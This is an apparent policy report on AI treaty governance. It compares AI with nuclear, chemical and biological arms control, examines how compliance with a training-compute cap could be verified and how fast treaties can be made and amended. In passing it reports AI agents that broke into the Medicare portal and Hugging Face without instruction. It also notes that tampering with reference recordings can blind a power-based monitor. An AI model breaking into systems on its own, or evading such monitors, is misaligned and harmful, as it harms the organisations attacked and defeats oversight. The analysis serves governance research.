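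### Comparing the two technologies

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that these agreements depended on features of nuclear technology that AI lacks. Afina and Lewis (2023) make this case in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a commentary for the London policy institute Chatham House. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, and the world has seen what the weapons do. AI is general-purpose software used throughout society, so they think it would be difficult or impossible to contain. These differences are best examined separately because they do not all support the same conclusion.

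A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the nearest equivalent scarce input for AI is the advanced chip. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson (2023) reply to the critics that all computation takes space and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. Chips are in one respect easier to control, because so few companies can make the best ones. But they emit no radiation, and a finished model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. The comparison of inputs therefore favours continuity with past treaty practice for rules on training advanced models, but a break for rules on who may possess them afterwards.

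**Number of producers.** Five countries had tested nuclear weapons when the NPT opened for signature. Nearly all the companies with the most capable AI models are in the United States or China, so an agreement could start with even fewer governments. This favours continuity with past treaties, but perhaps not for long. If the computing needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues report, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 of the same chips in three years and about 40 in five. Nuclear technology also became easier to acquire, since centrifuges enrich uranium far more cheaply than the plants of the 1940s did, but a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material.

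Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the economic value of nuclear technology was unclear in the 1940s, whereas AI is already a major industry. The NPT also let countries keep their reactors while giving up bombs, but the same AI model that writes a company's software may also be able to break into a government server.

Röhrlich warns against making this contrast too sharp. Most crises over nuclear proliferation have been disputes about where peaceful use ends, and states had to negotiate that line because the technology has no natural dividing point. A centrifuge plant that makes fuel for a power station can make material for a bomb by enriching the same uranium further. AI's civilian value is still a reason to think it breaks with past treaty practice, because a strict limit on AI would probably require its parties to give up much more than the NPT did.

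Nobody can use a nuclear weapon in secret, and monitoring stations can detect most underground tests. The use of AI is much harder for outsiders to see. Australia learned of the Medicare breach nearly twelve weeks after it happened, and only because OpenAI reported it. This difference clearly supports the case for a break with past treaty practice in rules on how governments and companies use AI. It matters less for rules on building AI, because the NPT also deals mainly with building weapons, which countries try to do in secret.

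**Agreement on the danger.** Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI". The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins and the Call for Control have happened since then. The break-ins are good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence that AI could destroy civilisation. Doubts about the largest risks therefore remain reasonable, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has settled them.

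But governments did not agree on what to do about the bomb after Hiroshima either. The talks on the Baruch Plan failed within about sixteen months of the bombing, and the NPT took 23 years. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock persuaded world leaders to stop proliferation. Several people involved in early nuclear policy believed that they could not prevent it. Disagreement about AI's dangers supports the case for a break with past treaty practice, but by less than critics suggest.

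Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies build most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expected companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments did. That prediction now looks too strong, because a 2026 American directive in effect made Anthropic disable two of its models. Backovsky and Bryson also note that the IAEA can audit both private and public installations.

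Private ownership is still a reason to see transformative AI as a break with past treaty practice, partly because governments often have to rely on AI companies to tell them what the companies' models can do. In 1946, by contrast, the American government knew more about atomic bombs than anyone else did.

Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference that deserves at least as much attention. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from building more bombs, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful.

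Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the success of nuclear agreements depended on timing. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while only the United States had the bomb, because the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If AI never reaches a similar stalemate, the United States and China may never find it equally easy to stop.

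Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a substitute called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each country could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, so neither could safely race for dominance. This relies on each side noticing a dangerous project in time and being able to disable it. Nuclear deterrence requires less, since a country with a secure arsenal can retaliate even after a surprise attack.

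### What AI turns out to be like

How much these differences matter depends on how dangerous AI is and how expensive it remains to build. To explore this, Vermeer compares generative AI, which produces text, images or code, with four older technologies. His ratings appear below, with a summary of who made the rules.

| | Nuclear technology | The internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
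| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who made the rules | States | Mostly engineers and private bodies | The US government, through export controls | Scientists, then national regulators |

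The internet is the most encouraging of the four cases. The American government paid for the early research and then deliberately handed control to private organisations, which still write technical standards through an open process. That worked partly because the early internet seemed to pose no great danger.

The American government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. Determined foreign users got them anyway, and there is some evidence that American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Manufacturers also built weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, which contributed to security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any AI policy that depends on stopping the distribution of software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

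Scientists took the lead in setting limits on genetic engineering. Before they agreed on guidelines at Asilomar, they voluntarily stopped some experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people, including Soviet scientists, attended the conference. Such norms were less effective in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of his country's rules.

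Vermeer's rating of genetic engineering as having no military use is questionable. He bases it on the period around Asilomar and leaves out biological weapons. While Soviet scientists were joining the consensus at Asilomar, their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The scientists' agreement did not restrain their government, which is a serious weakness in genetic engineering as a model for AI.

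Vermeer then imagines three ways AI could turn out:

- AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. Parts of the nuclear model, possibly including an agency like the IAEA, would then be useful.
- AI poses little risk to safety or national security. Governments could follow the internet model and leave most of the rules to private bodies.
- AI is dangerous but cheap to develop. Aggressive controls might fail as they did for encryption, and shared norms like those in genetic engineering might work better.

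The argument that AI poses little risk is hard to defend in late 2026, now that AI agents have broken into real organisations without anyone telling them to. Vermeer also wrote in 2024 that accounts of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of scenarios for nuclear war. This is still largely true of the worst outcomes, but not of cyberattacks by AI agents, since companies and governments can now study actual cases.

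The most advanced models fit the dangerous and expensive case fairly well, because training one takes a large cluster of specialised chips. Models a little behind them are closer to the dangerous and cheap case, especially when companies publish the weights for anyone to download. Vermeer recognises that different kinds of AI may need different rules. The harder problem is that a single capability can move from the expensive case to the cheap one within a few years, as it becomes cheaper to train a model that has it.

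A nuclear-style agreement could therefore plausibly delay when many people have a dangerous AI capability. But it is unlikely to keep that capability scarce for half a century, as controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have helped to do for nuclear weapons. The value of the delay would depend on how governments used it, for example to repair vulnerable software before more attackers could exploit it.

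### What the comparison is good for

These mismatches would make the comparison useless if writers used nuclear history only to find institutions to copy. Hatz, a political scientist in Uppsala, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history and found that many use it in other ways.

She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that linked AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", and found more in their reference lists. She included only works that focused mainly on AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations about AI, and arguments for extending existing agreements or law to particular AI applications. As a result, the sample probably over-represents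 people who think nuclear history is useful, and it largely omits the view that current law is enough.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

1. **The early years of a powerful technology.** Ord, for example, finds that Soviet spies penetrated the secrecy of the wartime bomb project. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.
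2. **Rivalry and international security.** Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find that spending on safety can paradoxically increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
3. **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA appears often here, but most of the works that discuss it stress its limits as a model for AI.
4. **Safety regulation within countries.** This newer and more optimistic group borrows from the rules for nuclear power, such as requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level.

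Her main conclusion is that an analogy can be useful without a close match between the technologies. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, shows which failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

The warnings are the most convincing of these uses. The Baruch Plan gives good reason to avoid an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead, whether or not chips resemble uranium. People have long used the plan this way. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study issued just after the SALT I agreements, offered the reasons for the plan's failure as preparation for the next round of talks. Zaidi and Dafoe sensibly caution that the early nuclear years are a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

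In the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, senior American officials seriously proposed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, so similar ideas for AI are not absurd. But their government lost hope in international control within months. A crisis may make radical plans respectable but leave too little time to negotiate them.

Familiar concepts can also mislead. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, accept that AI differs from nuclear weapons in being private, digital and faster to develop. They use the nuclear comparison anyway, partly for the good reason that it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust and verifying agreements. They also say that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the comparison easier to explain but no more accurate.

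ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws the more hopeful lesson from the SALT agreements that even bitter rivals can cooperate when the stakes are high enough. This is true, but by 1972 both superpowers had large arsenals, and each could expect to have enough weapons left after the other's first strike to retaliate. The United States and China have no comparable assurance about AI.

Perhaps the most practical lesson is about timing. Backovsky and Bryson stress that the IAEA had years to build up its expertise and legitimacy before the NPT entered into force and gave it a much larger job. The gap was thirteen years. If a disaster suddenly made governments willing to sign an AI treaty, no competent organisation would be ready to carry it out unless they had started building one earlier.

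Afina and Lewis also see a case for an international AI agency, but they would model it on the climate panel or the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its radio rules at regular conferences. Such an agency could collect evidence and develop standards while governments disagreed about stronger measures. Backovsky and Bryson hope an agency could eventually help enforce a treaty, but Afina and Lewis do not believe IAEA-style inspections would work on software.

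## Whether compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

Afina and Lewis have a point, because inspectors cannot weigh a computer program. Most plans for checking an AI treaty avoid this problem by having inspectors look at chips and data centres. These are physical, like the material and factories that inspectors already check under older treaties, so the record of those treaties is a reasonable guide to what inspection can achieve.

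### How states check older treaties

Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A country tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare its records with what they measure on site. They look for a gap as large as what the agency calls a "significant quantity", which is about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Between visits, the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to show whether anyone has moved the material, according to Scher and colleagues.

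Bookkeeping covers only what a country declares. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Iran began investing in a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. An opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it in 2002. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and much closer inspection in return for relief from the sanctions. That deal broke down even though the inspections worked. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran kept to it for a while, as the inspectors confirmed, then gradually stopped complying as American sanctions tightened.

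The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match for AI because it has to cover a large private industry. Chemical companies need phosgene to make plastics, for example, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and plants that make more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check that a plant matches its declaration and is not making anything forbidden.

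A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected country cannot refuse it. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The attacks left victims, so they were hard to keep secret, and OPCW investigators later attributed several of them to the Syrian air force. In April 2021 the other members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation. Stronger measures needed the approval of the Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria.

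The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to send in annual reports on research laboratories, vaccine factories, disease outbreaks and similar matters, and a three-person support unit handles the paperwork. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention while its secret Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992 and agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits tailed off and ended within a few years.

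The United States raised two objections to inspections for biological weapons that also apply to AI. In 2001 it rejected an inspection protocol that governments had negotiated, and its ambassador said that a cheat could still hide significant work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues also mention American concern about protecting companies' secrets.

None of these cases first came to light through a routine inspection. Routine inspections still help. Iran had to build in secret partly because inspectors were watching its declared sites, and secrecy is slow and expensive. But inspectors seem better at establishing the facts once someone tells them where to look than at finding a hidden programme themselves. A secret training run would leave no victims, so an AI treaty would depend heavily on insiders. The superintelligence draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement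 that stopped them from reporting a violation, and would offer them asylum.

Finding a violation does not end it. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone and that the OPCW relies largely on its own members and the UN Security Council for enforcement. The United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so an AI agency that reported to the Council could not count on it to act against either country.

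### What inspectors would check for AI

To enforce a cap on training, inspectors would need to know who has the chips, where they are, how large each training run is and what else the chips are being used for. The available methods are at very different stages of development.

| What to check | Exists now | In development | Proposal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Sales and ownership records | Identity checks on customers who rent chips | A treaty register of every chip |
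| Location of data centres | Satellite images and power records, for large sites | Ways to find smaller sites | Inspections of suspected secret sites |
| Size of training runs | Developers' own figures | Re-running part of the work; cryptographic proofs; counters built into chips | Advance approval by foreign inspectors |
| Use of compute | Software that recognises training when the owner cooperates | Power sensors that catch disguised training | Recorders for all data-centre traffic |

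**Chip supply** is the easiest of these to check because few companies are involved. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A treaty body that could demand sales records would presumably do better. But a million chips is still a lot, and a register that covered only new production would miss them.

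**Location** is harder to check. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of those chips to specific facilities, though it looked only for very large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but none of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a whole facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

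Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with fewer than 10,000 chips are much harder to detect, and that a determined government might hide even 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that suppliers of specialised equipment could provide further leads, but that inspectors would struggle to find a well-guarded site that was underwater or otherwise hidden.

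Regulators learn the size of a training run from the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether they get the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this method as an option, but the method may require a company to show inspectors its code and data.

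Engineers are working on ways to prove what a chip computed while revealing less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sets out the trade-offs. Secure areas inside chips are fast, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer, which would be awkward for China if the manufacturer were American. Replaying saved stages of a training run takes little computation but gives only statistical confidence. Cryptographic proofs don't require anyone to trust the hardware, but they take a lot of computation.

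A counter on each chip would be simpler to use. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but their designers meant them for finding bugs, not cheating. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. More generally, he finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

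**How chips are used** matters because they can either train a new model or run an old one. Software can already recognise training with about 95% accuracy when the owner of the chips cooperates. Researchers have also reported several tests of such methods against owners who try to disguise their work. These reports came after Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had done such tests systematically.

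The most encouraging result comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work and used it to flag anything else. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

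The test used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson also warns that an owner who tampers with the reference recordings can blind the monitor without anyone noticing. At the same false alarm rate per chip, a 10,000-chip data centre would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of these, since a large training run should set off many chips at once, but nobody has yet shown this on a real cluster.

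Monitoring network traffic could provide a second check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a data centre's cables and records the traffic in a way that both sides can trust. So far, the device is only a schematic design.

Even perfect versions of these tools would mostly catch forbidden training. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was using an already trained model, so a power sensor would probably have classed its work as permitted. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously.

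### The training cap in chips and days

The draft agreement sets three limits on training, all measured in arithmetic operations. It bans training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, and using more than 10^23 to further train a model that existed before the agreement. Any training run above 10^22 needs advance approval. The draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

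An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit format. Chips never run at full speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% of full speed, which is about 989 trillion useful operations a second, or 8.5 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, 10^24 operations take about 11,700 chip-days.

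If better algorithms make training ten times more efficient, 10^23 operations will produce a model as capable as one that took 10^24 before. The table rests on the assumption that clusters of every size run equally efficiently.

| Number of H100s | Time to train at the cap (10^24) | Time to train an equally capable model after a tenfold gain (10^23) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 73 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
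| 1,000 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 hours |

After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, the cap would still cover every run above 10^24 operations, but it would no longer cover the model it was meant to prevent. A developer could train that model with inspectors' approval, or secretly on 16 unmonitored chips in about ten weeks. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues report, a tenfold gain takes about 25 months. After a second tenfold gain, the same model would need 10^22 operations and about a week on those 16 chips.

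The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement, could respond by cutting the cap to 10^23. But to keep a forbidden run on unmonitored chips as slow as before, it would also have to cut the allowance from 16 chips to 1.6. That many chips would cost about $50,000 at 2025 prices, and a small company or a university department could easily own them. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the allowance to 8, and expect even 16 to be hard to enforce.

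The limit on further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP, which a cheat could already exceed on 16 unmonitored chips in about 73 days, without any improvement in algorithms. For this limit, the draft relies on other measures, such as whistleblowers and some monitoring of chip sales.

A higher cap would be much easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the strict limits in four proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^27 would occupy 100,000 H100s for 117 days, in a data centre that would be difficult to hide. If training became ten times more efficient, an equally capable model would need 10,000 chips for the same period, which is about the smallest site that satellites reliably find. After a second tenfold gain, it would need 1,000. A cap of 10^27 might therefore stay enforceable for a few years, but it would meanwhile allow models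 far more capable than those the draft would ban.

Chips can be counted more exactly than plutonium can be weighed, but the number of chips that inspectors would need to detect keeps falling. By contrast, the significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, depends on how plutonium behaves, which has not changed since states negotiated the NPT. Skilled bomb designers can manage with somewhat less, but they cannot cut the amount tenfold every two years. If they could, 8 kilograms would shrink to 8 grams in about six years, and the IAEA's system of accounts would not work. Even now, measurement errors at a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium can exceed 8 kilograms.

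### Familiar methods and new ones

Much of the work of checking compliance with an AI treaty would be routine for an arms inspector. Countries declared their warships under the 1922 naval treaty and the locations of their missiles under START I. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors stay outside certain factories for thirteen years to weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. Inspectors could watch a chip factory in a similar way, although chips are far easier to disguise than missiles. Private ownership is no great obstacle, since the US government permanently stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country.

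The standard of proof could also stay the same. The IAEA's seals show that someone has broken in, but they do not make it impossible to steal plutonium. Ansari sensibly argues that devices for monitoring AI chips likewise need only reveal tampering.

The draft's challenge inspections also copy those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Scher and colleagues changed the most important feature. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, while one under the draft goes ahead only if the United States and China both agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, which makes the draft weaker than the convention on this point. Both would still have their spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious.

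Other parts have no real precedent. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run above 10^22 operations before it began. Older treaties let foreigners check that a factory was obeying the rules, but did not normally give a rival power's officials a veto over a private company's next product. No earlier inspectorate has had to work out what a general-purpose machine is calculating while learning as little as possible about the calculation, or to keep tightening a numerical limit just to keep it meaningful.

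To slow that process, the draft's ban on research would have to be verifiable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes several possible methods, such as reviewing training runs on monitored chips for new techniques and checking training data for forbidden improvements. Checking whether AI models are themselves doing forbidden research would be especially difficult because a model can run on relatively few chips. To be confident, inspectors would have to monitor virtually every cluster that could run one. The draft would add auditors inside some organisations and interviews with researchers. IAEA inspectors also conduct interviews, but usually to find material or equipment, whereas a better training algorithm might exist only in a few people's heads.

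Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors have already found. They expect control of known facilities to remain effective even as the cap falls, because inspectors could have the power cut off if other methods failed. But inspectors could do this only while the host government cooperates. The paper deliberately leaves aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably the hardest part of checking compliance.

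Delay would also make compliance harder to check. If secure counters take between five and a half and eight years to develop and install, and the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, it will have fallen by a factor of at least 400 by the time the counters are in place. Scher and colleagues hope to shorten the wait by adding monitoring devices to existing chips, which they think might take one or two years once the technology is ready. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at the data centres and on switching off any chips the inspectors could not verify.

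An AI treaty signed soon could begin with inspections much like those for nuclear material, at large sites full of scarce equipment. If significant AI work kept needing less computing power, inspectors would increasingly face the problem that defeated the biological weapons protocol, because violators could do it in ordinary buildings that nobody had reason to declare.

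## Whether treaties can be made and revised fast enough, and whether they work

An AI treaty would be easier to check this year than in five years, so it matters how long governments take to negotiate one. Past technology treaties have taken anywhere from a few months to almost three decades to negotiate.

### Eight technology treaties

The table measures the time from each treaty's first serious proposal to its entry into force. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. *Vienna Convention*, by Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change, dates the first contacts between governments on ozone to 1981, but chemists had warned about the damage in 1974, and counting from that year would double the total.

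| Treaty | First proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | Total | The harm at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | Under 6 months | Five months after Chernobyl |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 6 years | Chemicals in wide use, most illness still to come |
| Landmine ban | 1992 | September 1997 | March 1999 | About 6 years | Mines already killing and maiming thousands a year |
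| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | December 1971 | March 1975 | About 7 years | Several national programmes, little use in war |
| Vienna Convention on ozone | 1981 | March 1985 | September 1988 | About 7 years | As for the Montreal Protocol |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | June 1968 | March 1970 | About 11 years | Five countries with the bomb |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | 1986 | October 1995 | July 1998 | About 12 years | No wide deployment |
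| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 29 years | Decades after mass use in the First World War |

The median is about seven years. All eight treaties date from before the number of new treaties fell, so a treaty made now could well take longer.

Only the laser protocol clearly came before its technology had done widespread harm. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) calls it the first ban in more than a century on a specific weapon before its wide deployment. The lasers were on the verge of large-scale production, according to a Red Cross statement that the Acronym Institute published. States adopted the 1985 ozone convention when companies were already selling ozone-depleting chemicals everywhere, but two months before scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica.

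The laser protocol was also one of the slowest of the eight, though drafting took very little of that time. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, a history from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that a few interested states opposed the original proposal and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Advocates of a treaty on superintelligence face a similar problem. As late as January 1995 an American delegate called a protocol inadvisable, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. States adopted one nine months later, after the Pentagon had changed its policy. The final text covered only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep their laser range finders.

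The fast treaties were made quickly for different reasons. The nuclear accident convention followed a disaster, required governments to do little more than warn others of an accident, and needed only three to join before it entered into force. The IAEA already existed, so governments could draft the text there and have the agency administer it.

The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until it was ratified by countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls. The United States or Europe could have held it up, but both ratified. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021), the economist Scott Barrett argues that countries want assurance that others will do their share, and that the Montreal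 Protocol provides it while the Paris Agreement on climate change does not.

The landmine ban came quickly because its supporters gave up on consensus. The conference that adopted the laser protocol in 1995 was also supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines, but it did not finish that task, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997, and they did, without the United States, Russia and China.

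The Chemical Weapons Convention had none of these advantages. The disarmament conference in Geneva needed consensus among Cold War rivals, who argued for years about inspections, and the treaty then needed 65 ratifications to take effect. A treaty requiring states to report AI incidents looks most like the nuclear accident convention and could plausibly be made quickly. A cap on AI training looks much more like the chemical treaty because it would need intrusive inspections and the participation of the leading powers.

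### How far AI could move in two years

Two years is an optimistic deadline for a negotiating group to produce a treaty text, given that talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade. The best-known measure of AI progress over such a period comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

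*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates are shorter. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

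A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in two years. That is about 11-fold growth if the doubling time is seven months, and 64-fold if it is four. If a model could manage one-hour tasks when two-year talks opened, its successors could manage tasks of about 11 or 64 hours when the talks closed.

These results are very sensitive to the doubling time. Using 4.2 months instead of four reduces the 64 to about 52, while using METR's own figure for the period since 2024, 89 days, raises it to nearly 300.

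The underlying measurements are also less reliable than the arithmetic. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026), so nobody can yet confirm a 64-hour result. A correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success, so they are a poor guide to messier jobs. A model's danger and usefulness also do not increase in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete.

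Over seven years, the median in the table, the same method gives about 4,000-fold growth at the slower rate and two million-fold at the faster one. Neither number is a forecast, but they show that negotiators could not reasonably expect a treaty written around today's capabilities to still fit when it entered into force.

A treaty does not have to keep up with every advance in AI. The laser protocol bans weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and that rule has not become outdated as lasers have improved. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents would probably age well too. A treaty that relied on a limit of 10^24 operations would need a quick way to change the number, because that limit would become outdated.

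### Changing a treaty without renegotiating it

The Montreal Protocol has the best-known method for revising a treaty quickly. Its parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the clause that makes the decision binding on every party, normally six months after the official notice. Unlike an ordinary amendment, an adjustment binds even the countries that voted against it.

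The parties soon used this power. In 1987 they had agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 the developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The 1992 adjustments became binding on every party about ten months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that most of the next set, adopted on 7 December 1995, became binding eight months later, on 5 August 1996.

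Governments probably accept being outvoted because the power to make adjustments is narrow. They cannot use it to add a new group of chemicals, which takes an amendment that each country must ratify. The Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons in October 2016, entered into force in January 2019. The text in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) shows that the amendment also extended the faster adjustment procedure to figures for how strongly certain chemicals warm the climate.

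The difference would matter a great deal for a cap on AI training. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues report, it would fall by about half in the eight months that the 1995 adjustments took, and to about an eleventh in the 26 months that the Kigali Amendment took. Negotiators could allow for an eight-month lag by setting the initial cap somewhat low, but to allow for 26 months they would have to set it so low that it stopped much more ordinary work.

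Technical annexes are another way to keep detail out of a treaty's main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls most closely in an annex, and the parties can change the list without ratification. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the parties agreed in November 2019 to add that family of poisons, with effect from June 2020. This was the first change to the list, and it took effect 27 months after the attack even though nobody openly defended the weapon.

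A later protocol is usually even slower, because it is a new treaty that each state can decline to join. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* notes that the 2003 tobacco convention gained a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which entered into force in 2018. The Montreal Protocol is the encouraging exception, because it came soon after its parent convention.

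Some proposed AI treaties would leave the parts that need frequent revision to technical bodies instead of diplomats. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a computing threshold above which developers must undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes could presumably update their tests as often as they liked. But the United States and China would each have to accept a pause on the advice of a network that included the other's officials.

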